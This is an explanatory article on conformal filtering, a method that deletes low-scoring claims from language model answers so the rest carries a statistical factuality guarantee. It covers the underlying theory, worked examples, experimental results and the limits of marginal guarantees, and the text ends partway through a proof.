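# Conformal Filtering of Language Model Claims: What the Factuality Guarantees Cover

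## What problem do these methods address, and what is conformal prediction?

Conformal filtering is a statistical method for removing doubtful statements from a language model's answers. Software divides an answer into separate claims, scores each one, and deletes those that score below a threshold. The user chooses how often the remaining text may contain something false, for example one time in ten, and the software uses a set of labelled examples to set the threshold. Related methods leave the answer whole and withhold it when confidence is low. The guarantees come from conformal prediction, a technique for attaching error probabilities to a predictive system's output without examining how the system works. Conformal prediction was already used for classification and regression when Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) adapted it to open-ended text in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*.

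Their own example is a one-sentence biography of Abraham Lincoln that gives his birthplace (Idaho), his office (16th president of the United States) and what he was best known for. The birthplace is wrong, since Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. Readers who already know Lincoln's life will spot the error, but they have little need for the biography. Other readers see three equally confident statements, and learning that the sentence is two-thirds accurate would not tell them which statement to drop.

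### What an average leaves out

Evaluators usually grade long answers by factual precision, which *FactCorrector* (2026) defines as the share of an answer's claims that a knowledge source supports. The average over many answers describes the model's overall accuracy but is a poor guide to any single answer. For example, two models might each write twenty answers of twenty claims. The first makes one false claim in every answer, while the second writes nineteen answers with no false claims and one in which every claim is false. Both models score 95%, but only the second writes any answers that a user could rely on completely.

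What separates the two is the rate of response-level error, the event that an answer contains at least one false claim. On this measure current models look much worse than their claim-level rates suggest. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticFinBench*, put 230 financial questions from real users to 18 combinations of a model and a harness (the program that drives the model and supplies its tools). An automated auditor then checked every claim against the material that the agent had retrieved and, where that did not settle the matter, against outside evidence. Hallucinated claims made up between 0.03% and 2.38% of all claims, depending on the combination. The share of answers with at least one such claim ran from 0.9% to 47.0%. Five of the 18 show the spread:

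| Model and harness | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with a hallucinated claim | Answers with a hallucinated or unresolved claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 32.1 | 0.03% | 0.9% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 56.0 | 0.40% | 16.5% | 48.7% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi hosted | 72.9 | 0.45% | 22.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 126.8 | 0.62% | 41.7% | 66.5% |
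| DuMate, DuMate CLI | 38.7 | 2.38% | 41.7% | 90.0% |

Answer length explains much of this. DeepSeek on the Pi harness and DuMate are both at 41.7%, although DuMate's hallucination rate per claim is nearly four times as high, because the DeepSeek answers contain more than three times as many claims. If each Opus 5.5 answer had 56 independent claims with an error rate of 0.40% each, about 20% of the answers (1 − 0.996⁵⁶) would contain at least one error. The observed 16.5% is a little lower, presumably because errors cluster in the same answers.

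These rates leave out some errors, because Zhou and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated only if nothing in the agent's retrieved material supports it and outside evidence contradicts it. For example, one DeepSeek answer put average inflation for 1915–1970 at roughly 3%, a figure from a set of reading notes. The book behind the notes gives about 2.5%, but the claim wasn't counted because the retrieved notes supported it. The auditor agreed with financial experts on about 92% of its judgements, roughly as often as the experts agreed with each other, so a difference of a tenth of a percentage point between two claim-level rates means little.

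The same pattern appears in law. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested GPT-4 with a keyword search engine on questions about the European Union's data protection regulation. Hallucinations affected 2.9% of its claims but 30.8% of its answers. With GPT-5, the share of affected answers fell to 20.1%.

Even the claim-level rate is high on questions that researchers chose for their difficulty. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) ran three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and code. The best configuration they tried, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Outside the coding questions, a claim fails their test if its cited source does not exist or does not support it, even if the claim is true.

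OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these conversations should not be taken as rates in ordinary use.

### Claims, references and scores

A *claim* is a single statement, extracted from an answer, that someone can check as true or false. A *claim splitter*, usually a prompted language model, turns the answer into a list of claims. Checking a claim requires a *reference*, the body of knowledge used to decide whether the claim is true. Mohri and Hashimoto allow the reference to be anything from the Wikipedia pages on a subject to every fact that Google can reach. The choice makes a large difference. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the biographical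 claims that web search supported.

In conformal filtering, a claim is *factual* if whoever supplies the labels judges that the chosen reference supports it. A claim can meet this definition and still be false. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office, when the question is who holds it today. Copying the name is faithful to the passage, but the answer is false.

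The *claim score* is a number meant to be higher when a claim is more likely to be true. One way to get it is to ask the model how confident it is. Another is to sample several more answers to the same question and count how many repeat the claim. The *calibration set* consists of n questions and answers with labelled claims, and is used only to set the threshold. The *target error rate*, α, is the highest probability of a response-level error that the user accepts.

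Conformal prediction works with one number per case, so a filter has to reduce each labelled answer to a single *calibration score*, the lowest threshold that would have removed all of the answer's false claims. One false claim with a high claim score is enough to make the calibration score high. The new answer given to the user also has a calibration score, but it is unknown because nobody has labelled that answer's claims. The task is to bound this unknown score using the n known ones.

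### Exchangeability

An assumption called *exchangeability* connects the known numbers to the unknown one. It means that the calibration cases and the new case could come in any order without changing their joint probability. Statisticians more often assume that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that every case comes from the same source and no case carries information about another. This is a stronger condition than exchangeability, as *Making learning more transparent using conformalized performance prediction* (2020) points out, so i.i.d. data are always exchangeable.

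Draws can be exchangeable without being independent. Suppose two balls, one red and one black, are drawn at random from an urn. Red-then-black and black-then-red each have probability one half, so swapping the order changes nothing and the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because the first ball determines the second. Similarly, if a researcher draws the calibration questions and the test question at random, without replacement, from a fixed pool, the questions are exchangeable but not independent. Questions whose topics drift from month to month are generally not exchangeable.

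### From ranks to a threshold

Write R₁, …, Rₙ for the calibration scores and Rₙ₊₁ for the unknown score of the new answer, and suppose for the moment that no two are equal. Line up all n+1 from smallest to largest. Under exchangeability each of the (n+1)! possible orders is equally likely. The new score sits in position k in exactly n! of them, whichever k one picks, so

P(Rₙ₊₁ is in position k) = n! / (n+1)! = 1/(n+1).

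The new score is as likely to be the largest as the smallest or anything in between. In the words of *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025), the test point has "no special status" among the calibration data. Adding up the first k positions gives a probability of k/(n+1) that the new score is among the k smallest. The user wants this probability to be at least 1−α, and the smallest whole number that achieves it is

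k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The new score's position among all n+1 scores can be bounded using only the n calibration scores. If the new score is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score, at most k−1 calibration scores are below it, so its position is k or lower. If it is above, at least k calibration scores are below it, so its position is k+1 or higher. The k-th smallest calibration score can therefore serve as the threshold, and the new score is at or below it with probability at least 1−α. This procedure is called *split conformal prediction* because the data used to build the scoring rule are kept separate from the calibration data.

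With n = 19 and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores. The new score is equally likely to fall in any of twenty positions relative to the calibration scores, and in eighteen of them the filtered answer contains no false claims. If the 18th smallest score is 0.74 and the 19th is 0.91, a new answer that needed a threshold of 0.80 keeps a false claim after filtering, and so does one that needed 0.95. These answers fall in the other two positions, which have a combined probability of 2/20, the 10% that the user accepted.

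Without the "+1" in the formula, coverage can fall short of the target. With twenty calibration answers, the plain 90th percentile is the 18th smallest score, which covers the new answer with probability 18/21, or about 86%. The formula instead gives ⌈18.9⌉ = 19, and the 19th smallest score covers the new answer with probability 19/21, or about 90.5%. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes the same correction by adding an imaginary calibration score of infinity, which treats the unseen case as having the worst possible score.

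Rounding up adds little to the coverage, the probability that the guaranteed event occurs. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) bounds coverage between 1−α and 1−α+1/(n+1), so with n = 99 calibration answers the excess is at most one percentage point.

A claim score that counts repetitions in five sampled answers can take only six values, so scores can tie. Adding a little random noise breaks the ties and keeps the distribution of the ranks independent of the distribution of the data, as *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Mohri and Hashimoto also add such noise. Without it, the lower bound of 1−α still holds, but the upper bound can fail.

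### How many labelled examples a target requires

The k-th smallest of n scores exists only if k is at most n. Since n is a whole number, ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ ≤ n holds exactly when (n+1)(1−α) ≤ n, and rearranging gives

α ≥ 1/(n+1).

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) calls a pair of n and α feasible if it meets this condition. An α of 10% requires at least 9 calibration examples, 5% requires 19, 1% requires 99, and 0.1% requires 999. With fewer examples, the only valid threshold is infinity, so the filter deletes every claim. With exactly the minimum, the threshold equals the largest calibration score, so a single calibration answer determines how much of every future answer the filter keeps.

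Each calibration example is a whole answer with all its claims labelled, so even the smallest possible calibration set takes a lot of labelling. A 1% target needs at least 99 answers, or about 5,500 claims at Opus 5.5's rate of 56 per answer on the financial questions. Fan and colleagues report that two annotators needed around ten hours to label a little over 120 claims about research papers. At that pace, 5,500 claims would take more than 450 hours. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers per dataset and tested the guarantee by repeatedly calibrating on a random half. With 25 answers, the lowest available target is 1/26, or about 3.8%.

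### What the argument needs

The derivation makes no assumptions about the language model, so the same probabilities hold for a commercial system whose weights and training data are unknown. The guarantee also holds when the claim score is poor, even for the purely random scores that Mohri and Hashimoto include among their baselines. But with random scores, a false claim is as likely as any other to get the top score, so the threshold ends up high and the filter removes true claims along with false ones. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claim, which is why Huang notes that the method's validity does not ensure informative answers.

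The argument requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, which depends on how the answers are processed as well as how the questions are chosen. The same model, splitter and scoring rule must be used for both, and the developer must fix the scoring rule before looking at the calibration labels. If a developer tunes the scoring prompt on the same 99 answers that later set the threshold, those answers will tend to have lower calibration scores than a new answer would, so the new answer is no longer exchangeable with them.

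The labels also matter, because the threshold controls only the errors that the labeller would have marked. If the labeller habitually misses a type of falsehood in the calibration set, the filter can let that type through in new answers without it counting against the 10%.

The probability is over the calibration set and the new question together. If someone repeated the procedure with fresh calibration answers and a fresh question each time, a false claim would survive the filter in at most a fraction α of the repetitions in the long run.

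## How does conformal filtering produce an answer with a guarantee?

Mohri and Hashimoto's method has two stages. A developer first sets the threshold using the calibration set, and the software then applies that threshold to every new answer. Setting the threshold takes six steps:

1. The language model answers each of the n calibration questions.
2. A claim splitter turns each answer into a list of claims.
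3. The software gives each claim a score.
4. A person labels each claim as factual or not.
5. For each answer, the software finds the lowest safe threshold. This is the score of the answer's highest-scoring false claim, or the lowest possible value if the answer has no false claims.
6. The software sorts these n calibration scores and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, as in the ranking argument above.

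When a user asks a new question, the model writes an answer, and the software splits it into claims and scores them in the same way. It then deletes the low-scoring claims and merges the rest into prose.

In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 wrote the answers, split them into claims and merged the claims that survived filtering. Under the merging prompt, GPT-4 could use only the surviving claims, and if there were none, it had to reply that it didn't know enough to answer fully. The merged prose can read oddly. For example, the filtered answer to a question about where the basketball player Donovan Mitchell went in the draft began "Donovan Mitchell, who is a person, was picked 13th overall", presumably because GPT-4 had listed his being a person as a separate claim.

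Splitting the answer into claims also reduces labelling. An answer with 20 claims has up to 21 filtered versions, from the full text down to nothing. If merging neither adds nor removes a claim (an assumption that a later section examines), a developer can label the 20 claims once and work out which versions are free of errors. A developer who does not trust the merging step can label the merged text at each level instead, but this takes more work.

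### How one answer can stand for a set

Conformal prediction normally returns a set. An image classifier might return "wolf or husky", with a guarantee that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1−α. This is hard with open-ended text, because nobody can list and score every possible answer. Mohri and Hashimoto avoid this problem by using a single answer to represent a set of statements.

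One statement *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For an answer y, they define the *entailment set* as every statement that entails it:

E(y) = {y′ : y′ ⇒ y}.

For the question of where Lincoln was born, Mohri and Hashimoto use the reference answer "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". Suppose a model answers "Kentucky". The reference entails this, so the reference is a member of E("Kentucky"). Many false statements are members too, such as "Louisville, Kentucky", but that does no harm. If the model answers "Idaho", the entailment set contains only statements that put the birth in Idaho, and the reference is not among them. In general, writing y* for the reference,

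y is correct ⇔ y* ⇒ y ⇔ y* ∈ E(y).

This follows from the definition, so it adds no knowledge about Lincoln. It is useful because conformal prediction can guarantee that a set contains the reference, and this equivalence turns that into a guarantee that a piece of text is correct. The software never has to write out the set.

Deleting a claim enlarges the set. A statement entails a whole answer only if it entails every claim in it, so for an answer with claims c₁, …, cₘ,

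E(y) = E(c₁) ∩ E(c₂) ∩ … ∩ E(cₘ).

The set of statements that entail an answer is the intersection of the sets for its individual claims, so deleting a claim can only enlarge the set or leave it unchanged. Suppose an answer claims that Lincoln was born in Idaho and that he was the 16th president. No true statement about his life entails both claims. Once the software deletes the birthplace, the set includes every statement that entails that he was the 16th president, including a full and accurate biography. If the software deletes everything, the set contains all statements, since any statement entails an answer that asserts nothing. Some level of deletion therefore always makes the answer correct, though the answer may then be empty.

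The labeller can decide what counts as entailment here. The mathematics requires only that an expert, a crowd worker or an automated fact checker give each answer a yes-or-no verdict, and that the empty answer always pass.

### The earlier approach: a set of candidate answers

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) handles open-ended text by building a set of answers. The model writes one candidate after another. The software discards a candidate if it is too similar to an earlier one or if its estimated quality is too low, and it stops once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. Calibration fixes the cut-offs for similarity, quality and confidence so that the set contains at least one acceptable answer with probability at least 1−ε. In a simplified case where each candidate independently has a 30% chance of being acceptable, seven candidates are enough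 for a 90% target, because the chance that all seven fail is 0.7⁷, or about 8%.

One of their applications was writing chest X-ray reports. A radiologist who receives five candidate reports knows that at least one is probably acceptable, but not which. Claim filtering would give the radiologist a single report that probably contains no false claim, although it might leave out a finding. The single report is easier to use for someone who cannot judge the candidates.

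The two methods also differ in whether they can meet a strict target. Quach and colleagues allowed at most 20 samples per question, so if a model seldom writes an acceptable answer in 20 attempts, no choice of cut-offs can meet such a target. A filter can meet any target that its calibration set is large enough to support, though it may have to delete every claim to do so.

Their method can also select individual sentences from the candidates, an early form of claim filtering. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1−α, all the selected sentences are correct. This guarantee itself holds with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration data, and the experiments set δ to 5%. Mohri and Hashimoto average over calibration sets instead, which lets them use the simpler ranking argument.

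### The theorem and its proof

Write F_t(x) for the answer to question x after filtering at threshold t, and q̂ for the threshold that calibration produces. Suppose that the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, that no two calibration scores are equal, that the highest threshold gives the empty answer, and that α is at least 1/(n+1). Mohri and Hashimoto prove that

P(Y*ₙ₊₁ ∈ E(F_q̂(Xₙ₊₁))) ≥ 1−α.

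Since an answer is correct exactly when its entailment set contains the reference, this means the filtered answer contains no false claims with probability at least 1−α. If raising the threshold can only enlarge the entailment set, that probability is also at most 1−α+1/(n+1).

The proof depends on how they define the calibration score. For a question x with reference y*, it is

r(x, y*) = inf{t : y* ∈ E(F_j(x)) for every j ≥ t},

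where "inf" means the lower limit of the values that qualify. In words, r is the lowest threshold from which the answer is correct and stays correct at all higher thresholds. At least one threshold always qualifies, because the highest gives the empty answer. The lower bound then takes three steps:

1. By the ranking argument, the new answer's score rₙ₊₁ is at or below q̂ with probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α.
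2. If rₙ₊₁ is at or below q̂, then q̂ is one of the thresholds at which the new answer is correct, by the definition of r.
3. So the filtered answer is correct whenever the event in step 1 occurs, and the probability that it is correct is at least 1−α.

The upper bound assumes that the entailment sets only grow as the threshold rises. Then no threshold below rₙ₊₁ is safe, so the filtered answer is correct only when rₙ₊₁ is at or below q̂. This happens with probability exactly k/(n+1), and rounding up to get k adds less than 1/(n+1) to 1−α.

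Mohri and Hashimoto's filter keeps a claim that scores exactly the threshold, so a false claim with that score would survive. This doesn't affect the guarantee under the assumption that there are no tied scores. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by keeping only claims that score strictly above the threshold, and the example below follows that rule.

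Ties also occur among answers with no false claims, which all share the lowest possible calibration score. If 78% of a model's answers are already free of errors and the user asks for 70%, the filter will usually delete nothing and correctness will stay near 78%. That exceeds the upper bound unless the calibration set is very small, so the upper bound applies only when the filter must delete claims to reach the requested level.

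### Why a safe threshold must stay safe higher up

The threshold comes from other people's questions, so it is usually higher than the lowest threshold that would have worked for the new answer. Step 2 of the proof requires the answer to be correct at that higher threshold. This always holds when the software only deletes claims, because raising the threshold cannot restore a deleted false claim.

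With some methods of making an answer less specific, a correct answer can become false as the threshold rises. Suppose a language model rewrites the whole answer at each threshold, and one answer is correct from 0.4 to 0.6, contains a new error between 0.6 and 0.7, and is correct again from 0.7 upwards. If the developer recorded 0.4 as the calibration score, the proof would count a threshold of 0.65 as a success even though the user received a false answer. Defining the score as the lowest threshold at and above which the answer is always correct gives 0.7 and prevents this mismatch.

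Rewriting is useful when an answer contains only one claim, because a filter can only keep or delete that claim. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) replaces such claims with vaguer ones. Asked when Brexit happened, a model might answer 2020 most often and 2019 or 2016 in other samples. The method starts from the most common answer, adds the answers closest to it, and has a language model write a claim that covers the group, for example that Brexit happened in 2019 or 2020. The vaguer claim has a larger entailment set, as a shortened answer does. But a prompt cannot ensure that each rewrite is vaguer than the one before, so Jiang and colleagues use Learn Then Test, a calibration technique that Quach and colleagues also use. It runs a statistical test on each setting and does not need the levels of vagueness to be in order.

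### A worked example

Suppose an astronomy website wants its filtered answers to be free of false claims with probability at least 80%, so α = 0.2. The developer picks nine visitors' questions at random, each about a body in the Solar System, has a model answer them, and labels the claims. The scores below are invented. The answer about Mars contains four claims:

| Claim about Mars | Claim score | Label |
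|---|---|---|
| Mars has two moons | 0.96 | True |
| A Martian year lasts about 687 Earth days | 0.83 | True |
| Deimos is larger than Phobos | 0.62 | False |
| Asaph Hall discovered both moons in 1877 | 0.58 | True |

Phobos is in fact the larger moon. Deleting the false claim takes a threshold of at least 0.62, which also deletes the true claim about Asaph Hall. The calibration score of this answer is therefore 0.62. The developer does the same for all nine:

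| Answer about | Scores of true claims | Scores of false claims | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.97, 0.90, 0.66 | none | 0 |
| Venus | 0.95, 0.88, 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mars | 0.96, 0.83, 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Jupiter | 0.99, 0.93, 0.87 | none | 0 |
| Saturn | 0.98, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Uranus | 0.94, 0.68 | 0.77, 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Neptune | 0.92, 0.85, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
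| Pluto | 0.96, 0.74 | 0.89, 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Ceres | 0.81, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.44 | 0.70 |

In ascending order, the calibration scores are 0, 0, 0.33, 0.47, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.77 and 0.89. With n = 9 and α = 0.2, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.77. On these nine answers, this threshold would delete ten of the eleven false claims and seven of the 23 true ones. The false claim about Pluto, which scored 0.89, would remain.

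A visitor now asks about Titan, and the model's answer splits into five claims. The last column is only for the reader, since the website has no labels for this answer.

| Claim about Titan | Claim score | Filter | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan is Saturn's largest moon | 0.97 | Keep | True |
| Titan has a thick atmosphere, mostly nitrogen | 0.91 | Keep | True |
| Christiaan Huygens discovered Titan in 1655 | 0.86 | Keep | True |
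| Titan orbits Saturn about every 16 days | 0.70 | Delete | True |
| Titan is the largest moon in the Solar System | 0.64 | Delete | False |

After merging, the visitor might read: "Titan, which Christiaan Huygens discovered in 1655, is Saturn's largest moon and has a thick atmosphere made mostly of nitrogen." Filtering removed the false claim (Jupiter's moon Ganymede is larger), but also the true claim about the orbit. If the false claim had scored 0.80, it would have stayed, with nothing to distinguish it from the true ones. The 20% error rate allows for such cases.

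The result depends heavily on α. At α = 0.5, the threshold is the fifth smallest score, 0.55, and the filter keeps all five claims, including the false one. At α = 0.1, the threshold is the ninth smallest score, 0.89, and the filter also removes the discovery date. At α = 0.05, nine calibration answers are too few, so the filter deletes the whole answer.

### The 2024 experiments

Mohri and Hashimoto ran GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24 on the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets. The inputs were requests for biographies of named people (FActScore), queries that people typed into Google (Natural Questions) and competition problems (MATH). For MATH, each step of the solution counted as a claim. They did the labelling themselves, with the help of Google searches, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. They labelled each claim as factual, subjective,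 unverifiable or false, and accepted both factual and subjective claims.

To test the theorem, they calibrated on a random 25 of the 50 answers, measured correctness on the other 25, and repeated this 1,000 times. Average correctness followed the target closely. Random splitting makes the two halves exchangeable by design, so this confirms that the procedure behaves as the theorem predicts, but not that it would work on a live service. Correctness varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, which is roughly what chance alone would produce with 25 answers on each side.

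How much text survives is a separate matter, and the theorem has no bearing on it. To measure this they calibrated on all the answers but one, filtered the one left out, and went through the dataset in this way. With the score that counts repetitions in five more samples, the results were approximately these:

| Dataset | Answers with no false claim, before | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
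| FActScore | 25–30% | 80% | One half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | One quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | One tenth |

Filtering could also reach 95% on MATH, but with more deletions. The biographies improved the most and lost the most text. At α = 0.2, most of them lost about half their claims, so the filter was not simply leaving easy answers intact and deleting hard ones entirely.

Keeping half the claims can still leave very little information. GPT-4's biography of the architect Zelma Wilson described her work on solar energy, two public buildings and her mentoring of young architects. The filtered version, which counts as correct, was "Zelma Wilson was an American architect." The filter removed every claim about the athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the user got a suggestion to try a search engine, which also counts as correct.

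The filter gave a more useful result on a MATH problem that asked for i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 correctly found that i⁵ = i and i⁴⁵ = i, but it also gave i⁻²⁵ as i instead of −i, so its total was 3i instead of i. The filter removed the wrong step and the wrong total. This left i + i⁻²⁵ + i, a correct partial solution with one step left.

Filtering does not necessarily keep more of a newer model's answers. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered answers that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna wrote to Natural Questions after searching Wikipedia. Before filtering, 65% of the answers had support for every claim. Filtering at a 95% target left only 17% of the answers with any text, and 89% of those had support for every claim. The target counts empty answers as correct, and including them raises the 89% to about 98%, which is above the target.

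These results are not directly comparable with the 2024 ones. Rehman and Yeh scored claims by how closely they matched the retrieved passages and counted only supported claims as factual. They also calibrated on only 30 answers, so at a 95% target the threshold was the largest calibration score. One unsupported claim with a high score was therefore enough to remove every claim from most other answers.

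### Allowing some false claims

A user might accept an answer with an occasional mistake if it kept more text. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore offer a variant in which only a fraction a of the retained claims has to be factual. The calibration score becomes the lowest threshold from which the factual fraction is at least a and stays there at all higher thresholds. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, and the guarantee becomes

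P(at least a fraction a of the retained claims is factual) ≥ 1−α.

With a = 0.7 and α = 0.2, at least 80% of answers should have at least 70% of their claims factual. Setting a = 1 requires every claim to be factual, as in the original method. Later studies often keep that setting. For example, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses it with targets of 90% and 95%.

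In this variant, the condition about higher thresholds matters even though the software only deletes claims, because deleting a true claim can lower the factual fraction. The invented answer about Uranus has true claims at 0.94 and 0.68 and false ones at 0.77 and 0.49. Suppose a = 0.6. A threshold of 0.49 meets the requirement because two of the three remaining claims are true, but a threshold of 0.68 fails because it leaves only one true claim out of two. From 0.77 upwards, no false claims remain. The calibration score is therefore 0.77, even though 0.49 meets the requirement on its own. The theorem's upper bound no longer applies, because a threshold below an answer's calibration score can also meet the requirement.

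Mohri and Hashimoto tried a = 0.7 on FActScore, 0.9 on Natural Questions and 0.8 on MATH. The filter removed fewer claims, but they describe the gains as small. The astronomy example suggests why. With a = 0.6 and α = 0.2, the eighth smallest calibration score is still 0.77, so the user accepts a weaker guarantee and gets no extra text. The three highest calibration scores come from answers in which a false claim outranks one of the two true ones. When the threshold keeps that false claim but removes the true claim ranked below it, half of the remaining claims are false, which is too many for a = 0.6. The variant helps more at lenient targets. At α = 0.4, it lowers the threshold from 0.62 to 0.21. But like the reader of the Lincoln biography, the reader of such an answer knows that most of it is probably right but not which part is wrong.

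Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the average share of retained claims that are false. This guarantees less about any single answer, because an average of 10% could mean that every answer is one-tenth false or that one answer in ten is entirely false. Because the false share can rise as the threshold rises, they start at the safest threshold and lower it only as long as a cautious estimate of the average stays within the target. They tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions. Over 25 random splits, the average false share stayed at or below every target they tried, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods did.

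Their theorem is looser than the one for strict filtering because it allows the average false share to exceed the target. The size of the excess depends on how smoothly the false share changes with the threshold and on how far the threshold moves when one calibration answer replaces another. The false share in a single answer jumps each time a claim is removed, so the measurements are better evidence for claim filtering than the theorem is.

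## Does the guarantee hold for each question or only on average?

Suppose a website tells its users that 90% of its filtered answers contain no false claims. This could mean any of the following:

- On average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have collected and all the questions that users might ask, 90% of answers are free of false claims.
- With the calibration set that the developer did collect, 90% of future answers will be free of false claims.
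- Every question, or every type of question, has a 90% chance of getting an answer free of false claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem guarantees factuality only on average over calibration sets and questions, which statisticians call a *marginal guarantee*. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) examines which stronger guarantees split conformal prediction can give. With a large enough calibration set, coverage for that particular set is close to the target or above it. Guaranteeing coverage for each type of question requires changing the method. Guaranteeing it for each individual question is impossible without further assumptions, unless the output is nearly useless.

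### How much depends on the calibration set

A developer usually labels one calibration set and applies the resulting threshold to every later question. If the calibration answers happened to need unusually little filtering, the threshold will be too low, and users will see too many false claims until someone recalibrates.

To see how large this effect is, replace each calibration score with its percentile among all the answers that the system could give. If the cases are i.i.d. and no scores tie, these percentiles are n independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The threshold's percentile is the actual coverage, because a threshold at the 87th percentile is high enough for 87% of future answers. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, so coverage behaves like the k-th smallest of n such random numbers, which has a Beta distribution:

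coverage ~ Beta(k, n+1−k), with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.

When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, the mean is 1−α and the variance is α(1−α)/(n+2), as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. For a 90% target, the formula gives these values:

| Calibration answers | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 90% | Chance that it is below 85% |
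|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.1 points | 43% | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 45% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 48% | Almost zero |

More calibration data makes coverage miss the target by less, but not less often. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. With 100 cases, coverage varies so much that the marginal guarantee is a poor guide to what one system will achieve, according to *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025). But labelling 1,000 answers would take more than 4,500 hours at the pace estimated earlier.

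A developer with fewer calibration answers can compensate by setting a stricter target. To be 95% sure that the error rate is at most 10%, a developer with 50 answers has to use the second-highest calibration score as the threshold instead of the fifth-highest, which amounts to an ordinary target of about 4%. With 1,000 answers, an ordinary target of about 8.5% is enough. Quach and colleagues give this kind of guarantee, which holds with probability 1−δ over the calibration data.

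These calculations require i.i.d. cases, not just exchangeable ones. Suppose a developer calibrates on 19 answers chosen at random from a pool of exactly 20. The remaining answer is exchangeable with the others, so the marginal guarantee holds. But the 19 answers determine both the threshold and which answer remains. Given the calibration set, coverage is therefore either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the threshold works for that answer.

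### A 10% average can hide a 30% error rate

Even an unlimited calibration set would not remove the differences between questions. Suppose 80% of the questions to a biography service concern famous people and 20% concern obscure people. After filtering, the response-level error rate is 5% for the famous and 30% for the obscure. The average is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 4% + 6% = 10%,

so the service exactly meets a 10% target. Yet people who ask about obscure subjects get three times the target error rate. They ask a fifth of the questions and receive three fifths of the faulty answers, and they are probably the least able to spot the mistakes. The average also depends on the mix of questions, which may change after calibration, as a later section discusses.

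In a medical example from *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019), a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25. If the overall error rate is α, a group that makes up a share s of the cases has an error rate of at most α/s. At α = 10%, a fifth of the questions could have an error rate of up to 50%, and a tenth of the questions could all get faulty answers.

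A developer who can name the groups in advance can set a separate threshold for each one, using only that group's calibration answers. Vovk proved that the guarantee then holds within each group. The developer must choose the groups without looking at the calibration labels, and the software must be able to identify a new question's group.

Each group also needs enough calibration data. With 50 calibration answers, the biography service would have about ten for obscure people, one more than the minimum for a 10% target. The threshold for that group would be the largest of the ten scores, and the group's coverage would have a standard deviation of about eight percentage points across calibration sets.

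### Why no filter can do this for every question

At its limit, this remedy would give every question its own group, and most groups would have no calibration data. Vovk proved that no other method avoids this problem. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates's book contains a short proof of this result that applies directly to claim filtering.

Suppose a filter keeps the response-level error rate at or below 10% for every question, whatever the questions and the facts are like. Suppose also that one question is so rare that it will almost certainly never appear in the calibration set, and that we have one answer to it. We can compare our world with a second one that is identical except that this question and answer come up with a tiny probability ε, and every claim in the answer is false.

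1. In the second world, the n calibration cases include this answer with probability at most nε. If ε is small enough, the calibration data look the same in both worlds, so the filter treats the answer the same way in both.
2. In the second world, every claim in the answer is false, so the filter is correct only if it deletes everything. To keep the error rate at 10%, it must do so at least 90% of the time.
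3. It must therefore also delete everything about 90% of the time in our world, even if every claim in the answer is true here.

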